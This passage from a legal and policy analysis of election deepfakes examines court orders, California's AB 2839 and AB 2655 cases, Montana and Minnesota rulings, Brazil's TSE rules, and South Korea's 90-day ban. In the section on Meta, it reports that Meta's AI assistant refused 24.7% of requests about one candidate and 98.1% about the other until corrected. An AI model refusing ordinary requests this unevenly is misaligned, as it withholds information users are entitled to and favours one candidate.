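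This proposal is strong on scope. It would cover the consultant in the invented campaign, but probably not Kipp's cashier or Van Orden's August video. Nor could people avoid it by using a human impressionist, whose fake can do as much harm as one made with AI. A law that survives in court also deters better than one that a judge blocks before the election. But it is hard to prove what someone knew and intended, which lowers the chance of conviction. Powers Gardner and Cleland discuss Kramer's acquittal under older laws that did not mention AI, and still reject the idea that new technology needs its own law.

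Goldberg disagrees about how much the older laws cover. In *States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (2025), he compares what legislators said they feared from deepfakes with what existing laws were written to stop. The older laws mostly deal with voter intimidation, conspiracies against civil rights, robocalls and fraudulent fundraising, so they only partly address the newer worry that deepfakes will show candidates saying things they never said. Goldberg concludes that new laws are necessary. Powers Gardner and Cleland accept that there are gaps, so the dispute is partly about whether the law that fills them should mention AI.

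Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by defining the offence narrowly and setting a large personal penalty for committing it on purpose. That would be harder to treat as a price and would frighten satirists less than a large fine for any missing label, but it would not make the law act faster. Kipp complained on the first day she could, about a video whose publisher was known, and the Colorado hearing would not have finished any sooner if the fine had been $1 million.

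## Court orders before election day: California's deepfake laws

A candidate shown in a deepfake can ask a judge to order the clip's removal while people are still deciding how to vote, without waiting for its maker to be fined. In the deterrence condition, such an order raises q, the share of the benefit that blocking or removal takes away. It also adds a penalty, because anyone who disobeys it can face daily fines or jail for contempt.

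In the best-known American cases, makers of AI content won court orders before an election. Federal judges stopped California in 2024 and Montana in 2026 from enforcing deepfake laws against them.

### From complaint to appeal

Suppose the fake clip in the invented campaign for governor appears at 9 p.m. on Sunday, and the candidate it shows wants a judge to stop it. The candidate's lawyers need someone to sue and a legal claim, such as defamation or a breach of a state deepfake law. They file a complaint, a request for an emergency order and sworn evidence that the clip is false. If the fake alters real footage, they can show the judge the original. If it invents a whole conversation, as the Slovak recording did, the judge may have little evidence except the candidate's denial, and a candidate would have the same reason to deny a genuine recording.

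The lawyers must also notify the other side. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice only if sworn facts show that serious harm would come before the other side could respond, and if the lawyers explain what they did to reach the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Courts are stricter when the order restricts speech. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a ten-day ban on a white supremacist group's rallies because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group.

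The next step is to request a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial ends. Both sides submit evidence and written arguments, and the loser can appeal without waiting for the trial.

| Step | What happens | Realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Lawyers draft a complaint and collect sworn evidence | Half a day to several days |
| Notice | They contact the person they are suing | Hours for a known campaign; weeks for an anonymous account, if ever |
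| Temporary restraining order | A judge reads the papers and may hold a short hearing | One to three days |
| Preliminary injunction | Both sides present their case | Two weeks to two months |
| Appeal | A higher court reviews the decision | Days for an emergency request; often a year or more for a full decision |

The times for the first three steps are estimates for a well-prepared campaign. Recent challenges to deepfake laws give better evidence for the other two, because a challenger suing a state goes through the same steps. In California, a judge ruled 14 days after the request for a preliminary injunction. In Montana, the ruling took 61 days. In Minnesota, an appeals court ruled on a preliminary injunction 500 days after the lawsuit began.

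Even an extremely fast order would do little about the Sunday night clip. If every copy disappeared by 9 p.m. on Monday, the order would prevent 0.4% of the views of a clip with a three-hour half-life, or 25% with a 12-hour half-life. With the 12-hour half-life, the fake's value would fall from $200,000 to $150,000.

Orders work better against paid advertising, which reaches new viewers only while someone keeps paying for it. If a campaign spreads an ad evenly over the last 30 days and a judge stops it after 14, the order prevents about 53% of the broadcasts. But a campaign that knows how long an injunction takes can start the ad in the last two weeks.

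### How judges weigh a mistake

John Mendez, the federal judge in the California cases, set out the usual four-part test in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Someone who wants a preliminary injunction must show that

- they are likely to win the case;
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
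- the balance of hardships favours them; and
- the order is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if a later judgment could not put it right. Losing an election because of a fake would qualify, although a candidate might struggle to prove that the fake was likely to cause the loss.

The test does not say how sure a judge should be. John Leubsdorf, a law professor, suggested an answer in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978). A judge who rules before trial will sometimes be wrong, so Leubsdorf argued that the judge should choose the course that risks the smaller irreparable loss of legal rights. In 1986, Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, a dispute between a medical supplier and its distributor. The judge should grant the order when

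P·Hp > (1 − P)·Hd

P is the probability that the claimant is right. Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The order is justified when P is greater than Hd/(Hp + Hd).

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that a clip is an unlawful fake. If wrongly refusing an order and wrongly granting one would each do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 70 units from refusing and 30 from granting, so the judge should grant the order. When the two harms are equal, any probability above 50% is enough to justify an order.

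Now suppose silencing true speech counts five times as much, so that Hd is 500. Granting the order risks 150 units of harm and refusing it still risks 70, so the judge should refuse. The claimant would need a probability above five-sixths, or about 83%. At 90%, the judge should grant the order, because refusing it risks 90 units and granting it risks only 50.

Another judge on the case, Luther Swygert, dissented and objected to reducing the decision to a formula. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula is still useful because it shows how a judge can think a clip is probably fake and yet be right to leave it up.

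It also shows the drawback of waiting for better evidence. A judge who is 70% sure on Monday might be 95% sure on Thursday, after experts have examined the recording. That would meet even the higher threshold, but the vote would be over and the order could no longer prevent most of the harm.

### Why courts distrust orders against speech

A court order that blocks a clip before trial is a prior restraint. A person who faces a fine can still publish and contest the fine later, but a person under a court order usually has to obey it until a court lifts it, and can be punished for disobeying even if the order is later found unconstitutional. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court ranked prior restraints among the most serious and least tolerable limits on free speech.

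The Pentagon Papers case shows how even a brief order can do harm. In June 1971, a judge stopped the *New York Times* from publishing more of a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court lifted the ban 15 days later, and the newspaper resumed its series. If an election had fallen within those 15 days, the court victory would have come too late for voters to read the blocked articles.

The same could happen with a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe. The candidate swears on Sunday that it is a deepfake, and a judge blocks it on Monday. Experts confirm on Thursday that it is real, two days after the vote. Federal judges usually require the person who wins a preliminary injunction to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong, but money cannot make up for voters not having the recording when they voted.

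Neither kind of mistake can be corrected once election day arrives, so urgency alone does not favour an order. American law gives extra weight to the speaker's side. Mendez relied on earlier rulings that even a very brief loss of free-speech rights is irreparable harm. A candidate, by contrast, must show why a particular clip will do damage that a reply cannot undo.

California allows courts to forbid defamatory statements in some cases, but the main precedent, *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), concerned statements already found defamatory at trial. A trial over a clip posted on Sunday night would not finish before a Tuesday election. British law more readily allows judges to stop false statements about a candidate before a vote.

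### California's two laws

California passed its 2024 laws after Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign ad on 26 July. In the ad, an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video on X, which he owns, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and signed two bills on 17 September.

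The first, AB 2839, took effect immediately. It banned knowingly and maliciously distributing election content that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not. The ban applied only if the content would look authentic to a reasonable person and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Similar rules covered fakes of election officials, elected officials, ballots and voting machines that might falsely undermine confidence in a result. All the rules applied for 120 days before an election, and all except the ban on fakes of candidates continued for 60 days afterwards.

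Anyone who received a deceptive clip could sue the person who distributed it for damages and legal costs, or ask a judge to stop its distribution. Parody was allowed if it carried a label saying it had been manipulated. On a video, the label had to stay on screen the whole time and be at least as large as any other text.

According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block materially deceptive election content during set periods, label some other content as false, and give Californians a way to report posts. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could have asked a court to make a platform comply. The law was due to take effect in January 2025, so it could not have affected the 2024 vote.

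AB 2839 let so many people sue that a known author would have found it hard to escape a lawsuit. AB 2655 could have worked as a deterrent even if the author was unknown, because it relied on the platform as a gatekeeper. Reason's *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech* quotes a nonprofit official who helped draft AB 2839 as saying that the real goal was "just to have people not do it in the first place", not to win damages or court orders.

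### October 2024: the judge blocks AB 2839

Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), published by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the law firm that represents him. He asked for a preliminary injunction the next day, and California replied on 23 September. Mendez ruled without a hearing on 2 October, 15 days after the law took effect and 34 days before the presidential election.

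Because AB 2839 restricted speech based on its subject and content, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law, which requires the state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law covered far too much speech. For example, a false estimate of voter turnout made with AI might be unlawful if someone thought it would reduce confidence in the election result.

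He also objected to the parody label, which would have filled almost the whole frame of Kohls's video. He left in force only the law's rule for audio, which required a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and at least every two minutes in between. Mendez wrote that the rest mostly worked like "a hammer instead of a scalpel". California did not appeal this order.

### August 2025: two laws, two different grounds

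After the October order, the court combined Kohls's case with lawsuits by X, the video platform Rumble, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Mendez struck down AB 2655 at a hearing on 5 August 2025 and issued a written judgment on 20 August. He ruled that Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, overrides it. Section 230 generally prevents states from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) does not decide the free-speech arguments.

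That judgment protected only X and Rumble, but California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025).

Mendez ruled against AB 2839 on 29 August, this time on constitutional grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) finds that the law favoured some viewpoints because it punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not fakes that might help one. The law also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers.

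The order also finds the law too vague. A video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others, so nobody could know in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate's chances. When Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris video, which had prompted it, the state's lawyer would not take a position, so a satirist could hardly be expected to know what the law covered.

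Congress could revive something like AB 2655 by changing Section 230, though the free-speech arguments against it would remain. That change would not revive AB 2839, so California would have to write a narrower law or persuade a higher court that Mendez was wrong.

The final order on AB 2839 directly protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, another satirist, from state enforcement of the law. Another judge would probably take its reasoning seriously if the state tried to enforce the law against someone else. Cautious parodists might still worry about the law, even though anyone determined to deceive voters would have good reason to expect it to fail in court.

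California appealed on 19 September 2025. Cahill (2026), which represents X, says that outside groups and individuals filed 11 briefs supporting the challengers. In its own brief, the law firm argues that AB 2655 interferes with a platform's editorial choices. More than 14 months after the appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has not announced a decision.

### California's best arguments

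California argued that AB 2839 was aimed at deliberate deception. The law required knowledge and malice and covered only content that looked like an authentic record. On this view, it did not threaten obvious jokes and required only a label on less obvious ones. The legislature could also cite the fake Biden call in New Hampshire as a real case.

Mendez replied that American law protects many lies, even deliberate ones. The main precedent is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Laws against fraud and defamation are valid partly because they address specific harm. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result, whereas AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm. The state also weakened its argument about obvious jokes by conceding that a voter might have believed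 the Harris video was real.

These objections make deterrence harder because they favour harm-based penalties, which work poorly against election fakes. Mendez criticised AB 2839 for acting before harm occurred. He suggested limiting it to lies that actually interfere with voting, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. A ban on false voting information would still be act-based, but it would not cover a fake confession to taking a bribe.

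He also suggested allowing only candidates who had been harmed to sue. That would protect satirists from lawsuits by strangers with a political grudge. It would also make it less likely that anyone sues.

California's other main argument relied on an expert who said that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert answered that X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok were already checking claims on a large scale. Mendez found that the state had not shown that fact-checking and replies would fail. That was reasonable for a law whose restrictions began 120 days before an election, when a candidate usually has weeks to respond.

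The argument for answering fakes with more speech is less convincing for the last two days before an election. Wampler's *Deep Concern* discusses the "election-eve problem", the difficulty of exposing a fake before people vote. In the October order, Mendez quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 statement that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it, but did not separately consider a fake released when there was no time.

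A law limited to the final 72 hours would put that question directly to a court. It would cover much less lawful speech, but at the time when voters are paying most attention. It would still face objections over viewpoint discrimination, vague wording and prior restraint. A judge would also have very little time to decide whether a clip was real, so a quick hearing might help the state's constitutional case without making the court's decision more accurate.

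### Montana and Minnesota

Montana's law looks milder than AB 2839 because it allows AI attack ads that carry a notice. The law applies for 60 days before an election and covers content meant to injure the reputation of a candidate or party, or otherwise deceive a voter, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

The challengers were Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his committee, Accountability in State Government. They had sent voters AI-altered pictures of state legislators holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to represent bills the legislators had supported. Another mailer criticised a candidate's vote on fuel tax by showing the candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes these images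 as symbols of the candidates' voting records. Three candidates complained to the state.

Janet Ellis, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the law, pointed out that the mailers started from real photographs. She told the television station KTVQ that the law did not stop anyone from publishing such an image and "just requires disclosure" (*Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*). This is probably the state's best argument, because a voter might not realise that someone had added the flag, and a notice would make this clear without removing the criticism.

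Just before the hearing on 21 August, Montana's election regulator promised to dismiss the complaints. The challengers' lawyers said the state was trying to avoid a ruling it expected to lose. Lutey reports that Judge Susan Watters nevertheless found that the earlier complaints and the regulator's actions gave Bartel good reason to fear enforcement. On 16 September she blocked the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee, finding that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

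The order came 48 days before the vote and allowed the committee to run its general-election ads. It is a preliminary ruling by one judge and applies only to Bartel and the committee. It still matters to the many states whose laws require labels, because it suggests that a court may block a law even if the law lets people publish with a label.

Minnesota's stricter ban remains in force. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it in September 2024. A judge refused to block it, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which made it hard to claim an emergency.

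The ruling concerned delay and did not find that Minnesota's ban is constitutional. X has brought a separate challenge, which the state wants a judge to dismiss.

| Law | Latest ruling | Main ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | 29 August 2025 | Free speech and vagueness | State cannot enforce it against three named satirists |
| California AB 2655 | 20 August 2025 | Section 230 | State has agreed not to enforce it against any platform while the judgment stands |
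| Montana's label law | 16 September 2026 | Probable free-speech violation | State cannot enforce it against Bartel and his committee |
| Minnesota's ban | 9 February 2026 | Challenger waited too long | Ban remains in force |

### A case where the court acted in time

In October 2026, before the midterm elections, court orders temporarily halted federal ads that used taxpayers' money to promote President Trump and partisan messages. Democrats had objected to the ads, and the dispute was not about AI. On 25 November, 22 days after the vote, a federal judge declined to extend the ban, as PBS News' *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads* (2026) reports.

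It was easier to act quickly because everyone knew who was paying for the ads, and a court could order the government to stop them and prevent future broadcasts. The court also did not have to decide whether a recording was genuine, because the dispute was about using public money for partisan messages.

The free-speech problem was also smaller. The First Amendment protects people from the government, so a federal agency does not have the same right to advertise that a citizen has to criticise a governor. If the court halted the ads by mistake, the government could run them later.

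The error-cost formula may explain why the results differed before and after the vote, although the judge may have had other reasons. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the ads are unlawful. Before the election, wrongly allowing them would do 100 units of harm and wrongly stopping them would do 20. The expected harm is then 60 units if the court refuses the order and 8 if it grants it, so the court should grant it. After the election, the harm from wrongly allowing the ads might fall to 10 units. The expected harm of refusing the order would then be 6 units, less than the 8 from granting it, so the court should let the order end.

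A candidate attacked in a rival's AI ad would have some of the same advantages, because the rival is known and the ad may run for weeks. But the rival has free-speech rights that a government agency lacks. If wrongly silencing the rival is five times as bad as wrongly leaving the ad up, a court would need to see about an 83% chance that the ad is unlawful before stopping it, so a 60% chance would be well short of enough.

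## Brazil and South Korea: advance bans and removal within hours

American courts require strong evidence before they stop political speech, and there is rarely time to collect it in the last days of a campaign. Officials in Brazil and South Korea have less to prove, because both countries ban deepfakes in election campaigns whether or not they change anyone's vote. They can also act against a deepfake without waiting for a trial.

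Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE in Portuguese) runs national elections, writes the detailed rules for campaigning and judges disputes about them. South Korea's National Election Commission searches for fakes and asks for their deletion. South Korea held local elections on 3 June 2026. Brazil held a general election on 4 October and a presidential run-off on 25 October between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

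### How Brazil's rules grew stricter

The TSE introduced removal within hours in a resolution on 20 October 2022, ten days before that year's run-off. It could order a platform to take down claims that were false or seriously out of context and that harmed the integrity of the election. The platform had two hours from receiving the order, and owed 100,000 to 150,000 reais ($20,000 to $30,000 at five reais to the dollar) for every hour of delay. From two days before the vote until three days afterwards, the deadline was one hour. Brazil's chief prosecutor challenged the resolution as censorship, but the Supreme Court upheld it.

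In 2024 the TSE banned deepfakes from campaigns. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a critique by Brazilian civil-society groups, quotes the definition. It covers audio or video digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person, even with permission. Candidates who break the ban can lose their candidacy or office. Other AI content in campaign material needs a label. The 2024 rules also made platforms liable if they failed to take down certain kinds of unlawful content immediately during the election period.

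The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added a stricter ban for the end of the campaign. Nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. The ban runs from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after. If polls close at 5 p.m. on a Sunday, it begins at 5 p.m. on Thursday. The court approved it unanimously. Kassio Nunes Marques, the justice who drafted it, wrote that the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical stage of the election.

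Boselli and colleagues think the court had a case from Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI video appeared to show former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn and asking voters to support her opponent. A fake like the one of Catherine Connolly in Ireland would also break the new ban.

Under the 2026 resolution, once a platform knows that the court has ordered a post's removal, it must also take down identical or nearly identical posts without a new order. The court can warn other platforms about the same content. Such a warning might have helped in Slovakia, where a recording that one platform had blocked kept circulating on others.

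### What the judge no longer has to prove

These rules are act-based, so a judge applying the 72-hour ban must determine only whether AI made or altered the content, whether it features a candidate or public figure, and when someone posted it. The judge does not have to estimate how many people believed the content or whether anyone lost votes because of it. In the California cases, however, the judge wanted a closer link to such harm.

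The resolution requires immediate removal, either by court order or on the platform's own initiative, so the ban can also work without a judge. Suppose a fake appears at 9 p.m. on the Friday before a vote. The candidate's lawyers complain at midnight, a judge's order reaches the platform at 6 a.m., and the platform removes the fake an hour later. If the clip has a three-hour half-life, removal after those ten hours would prevent only about 10% of the views, while a platform that recognised the fake and removed it after 15 minutes would prevent about 94%.

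The main gain in speed comes from deciding in advance what is illegal. A one-hour deadline for obeying orders saves little time if the earlier steps take nine hours. But a platform acting alone must decide what is AI-made, and the risk of liability encourages it to remove genuine recordings as well.

Software can't yet reliably tell cloned voices from genuine ones. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on speech from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, using 2,000 genuine recordings of 40 speakers and thousands of fakes from several voice-cloning programs. The best detector wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine recordings and missed about 25% of the fakes. The other two flagged at least 90% of the genuine recordings.

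If a court received 100 disputed recordings, half of them genuine, the best detector would flag about 37 fakes and 21 genuine recordings. More than a third of the flagged recordings would be genuine. Some of the fakes in the test changed only a few words, such as "approved" to "rejected", and the researchers found these partial edits harder to detect than fully synthetic speech. Someone who edits a real speech might therefore be harder to catch than someone who fabricates a whole conversation.

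The 2026 resolution also lets judges shift the burden of proof, if they give reasons, when a complainant would find it too hard to prove digital manipulation. The person responsible for the content must then show how and when they used AI, and that the information is true. Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could exploit this rule against genuine recordings. Someone who filmed a candidate on a phone may have no technical record proving that the clip was made without AI, and someone who reposted it may not know how it was made.

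### Orders against late fakes

A Brazilian court acted within a day against a forged document in São Paulo's 2024 race for mayor. On the evening of Friday 4 October, two days before the vote, the candidate Pablo Marçal posted a false medical report that linked his rival Guilherme Boulos to cocaine. Boulos complained, and on Saturday one judge ordered platforms to remove the posts while another suspended Marçal's Instagram account for 48 hours. By then, the report had already been online on Friday night. The report was a forgery rather than a deepfake, and it came from a known candidate with a public account.

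Election procedure allows this speed. Under the TSE's procedural rules, deadlines for ordinary complaints keep running through weekends and holidays from 15 August of an election year. Court notices normally go out between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m., but a judge can order delivery at other times.

In 2026 the TSE acted against suspected deepfakes four days before the run-off. Lula's campaign complained about posts with artificial content on 32 social media profiles, and on Wednesday 21 October Nunes Marques, by then the court's president, ordered the posts suspended. Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) reported the order at 10:24 that night, more than 90 hours before the polls closed, which was enough time for an order to protect many voters. Jornal de Uberaba's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) attributes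 the claim that the posts contained deepfakes to the campaign, so it should not be treated as established for all of them.

The 72-hour ban began less than a day later. Anyone who reposted the same material after 5 p.m. on Thursday risked breaking the ban. Platforms that knew of the order already had to remove copies.

Earlier orders had targeted material from both sides. In August, Justice André Mendonça ordered the removal of a video that associated Flávio Bolsonaro with Daniel Vorcaro, a banker (Abrão, *Mendonça manda remover deepfake que associa Flávio a Vorcaro*, 2026). In September, the TSE told Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake that linked Lula's son to the diversion of social security money or face a fine (TARDE, *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios*, 2026). That order was simpler to enforce than one against 32 profiles because the court knew who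 had to obey it.

### Brazil's caseload in October 2026

By 1 October 2026, Brazil's electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and digital campaigning, compared with about 3,400 by the same point in 2022. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, reports that these made up 11.4% of all election cases, up from 4.1%. Those percentages imply a total of roughly 83,000 to 84,000 election cases in each year, so the increase did not come from a general rise in election cases.

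Most of the 9,571 cases were about irregular online campaigning, a much broader category than deepfakes. A narrower search by a Brazilian research centre and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 electoral court decisions about deepfakes since 2020. The number rose 356% in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*.

The presidential race alone had produced 804 technology-related cases at the TSE by 21 October, up from 325 in 2022. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) explains that requests to remove a post usually get a quick decision because they are relatively simple. Twelve other suits accused campaigns of abusing political or economic power, for which a winner can be removed from office. These suits need much more evidence, and lawyers close to the campaigns expected judgments nearer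 the 2030 election. A president accused of cheating might therefore serve most of a four-year term before a ruling, even though the court can remove a post within days.

### Meta obeyed late and in part

On the day of the first round, monitors found irregular political ads still running despite the rules, including scams that imitated the TSE and told people they could vote online (Melo, 2026, *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação*). Platforms should find ads easier to control than ordinary posts, since someone has to submit and pay for each one before it runs.

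Lula's coalition brought a case against Meta, accusing it of limiting the reach of the coalition's posts and neglecting its duties over ads and AI content. The TSE issued 17 orders, which applied until the end of the run-off and carried a daily fine for disobedience. Among other things, Meta had to block new AI content during the 72-hour ban, stop paid promotion on time and correct its labelling of AI content.

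After the run-off, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze assessed the results in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*.

| What Meta had to do | Bellizze's finding |
|---|---|
| Lift mistaken restrictions on the coalition's ad account | Done |
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Done |
| Suspend election ads from buyers with no right to place them | Done late |
| Investigate 255 profiles that the coalition called inauthentic | Done late |
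| Stop paid promotion on time and correct AI labelling | Not proved |
| Make its AI assistant treat both candidates alike | Done in part |
| Report within 48 hours on the steps it had taken | Not done |

Before Meta made corrections, its AI assistant refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other. Bellizze found no proof that Meta meant to favour anyone, but criticised it for supplying information late, in a foreign language or only in general terms. The opinion set a fine of 7.5 million reais, made up of three days at 500,000 reais and six at one million.

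At five reais to the dollar, that is $1.5 million. Meta's 2024 revenue was more than $160 billion, so it took in that much about every five minutes. It would be better to compare the fine with what Meta saved by complying late, but that amount is unknown. Changing advertising and labelling systems within days may cost a platform far more than deleting a clip, so a daily fine large enough to get a clip deleted may be too small to get those systems changed.

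### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea's ban took effect on 29 January 2024. From 90 days before an election, the Public Official Election Act forbids people to make, edit, distribute or post campaign deepfakes that are hard to tell from reality, even if they are labelled. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, about $6,800 to $34,000. Before that period, campaigns may use labelled AI imitations, but omitting the label can bring an administrative fine of up to 10 million won.

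The commission told internet companies that a deepfake broke the law if there was even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. As with Brazil's ban, nobody has to show that the fake misled a voter.

Enforcement began quickly. The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024) reported that the commission found 129 unlawful deepfakes between 29 January and 16 February 2024. The table gives the commission's deletion requests and criminal complaints for three elections. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. The 2026 figures come from *Deepfakes, real votes* and date from shortly before the vote.

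| Election | Deletion requests | Criminal complaints by the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 388 | None |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | None |
| Local offices, June 2026 (incomplete) | 8,832 | 2 |

In 2026 the commission also issued 32 warnings and asked for one criminal investigation. The total was still rising late in the campaign, and Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reported that it would probably exceed the 2025 figure.

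The first criminal complaint, on 9 February 2026, accused a candidate named Park of spreading false information with a deepfake. It came 114 days before the vote, so the 90-day ban had not yet begun, but false statements and unlabelled fakes were already unlawful. Park withdrew from the race two weeks later, whereas a court case would probably have taken months. If the complaint led to the withdrawal, it ended any chance Park had of winning, which is a much heavier loss than most fines.

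Fines had also come slowly. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes fines of 5 million won (about $3,400) each for two people in a small city. The commission announced them in December 2025, almost two years after the law took effect.

Five days before the June 2026 vote, the OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026) reported allegations that a campaign for governor of South Gyeongsang province had made and spread deepfakes to discredit an opponent. Police were investigating, and the suspects included public officials. If the allegations are true, the 90-day ban and the threat of seven years in prison did not deter them, even though they also risked their careers.

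### Have the bans deterred anyone?

Deletion requests rose 27-fold between the 2024 and 2025 elections. The count depends on how hard officials look as well as on how many fakes people make, so the rise may not mean that the ban failed. In 2025 the commission formed a special team and assigned a large staff to find false content, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election*. AI tools also became better and easier to use, and a presidential race attracts more attention than most parliamentary races.

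Suppose a ban reduces the number of fakes from 1,000 to 600, while the share that officials find rises from 10% to 60%. Deletions rise from 100 to 360, even though the ban prevented 400 fakes. Deletions can also fall simply because officials stop looking.

The only rough comparison with an election before the ban is discouraging. South Korea's justice minister said smear campaigns had increased by about 50% since the local elections four years earlier, according to Asia Business Daily. That figure includes smears made without AI, and deepfakes might have increased even more without the ban.

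A better test would use the date on which a ban begins. Researchers could count campaign deepfakes every day, with the same search method, for several weeks before and after the start of South Korea's 90-day ban. They could then compare the trend with campaign videos made without AI, which also become more common as a vote approaches. If deepfakes became less common relative to the other videos once the ban started, that would be evidence of deterrence. Brazil's 72-hour ban allows a similar test, though researchers would have to check whether campaigns had posted their deepfakes just before it began.

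Raza found that the expected wave of political deepfakes also did not appear in 2024 in the United States and Britain, which had no national ban of this kind. An election with few deepfakes in Brazil or South Korea would therefore be weak evidence that the country's law worked.

Punishment was rare in South Korea. In 2026 there were 8,832 deletion requests and three complaints or requests for investigation, or about one for every 2,900 deletions requested. If every post had a different author and all three cases ended in the maximum fine, the expected fine would be about $12 a post. This estimate leaves out prison, and it probably understates the risk for a prominent campaign, because one person can make many posts and the commission reserves criminal complaints for the worst cases. But most people who posted a fake seem to have risked little more than its deletion, so any deterrence would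 have to come mainly from losing views.

### Satire and harmless uses

Brazil's 2024 definition could cover a tribute that recreates a dead politician's voice, or a candidate's own AI double, even if neither deceives anyone. Election-law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes argued in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treated similar content inconsistently. AI can now generate from scratch a video that once required altering existing footage, so it was unclear which clips needed only a label and which were banned.

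The TSE did not settle this until after the campaign had begun. The justices discussed deepfakes behind closed doors on 18 August and made no official statement (Richter, *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*, 2026). More than 50 cases could depend on the court's interpretation (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*, 2026).

In early September, the court narrowed the ban. AI content now counts as a deepfake only if it is election propaganda, is realistic enough to pass for a real record, and is intended to alter a person's image or voice, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). This protects obvious cartoons, but judges must now also assess how realistic a clip looks.

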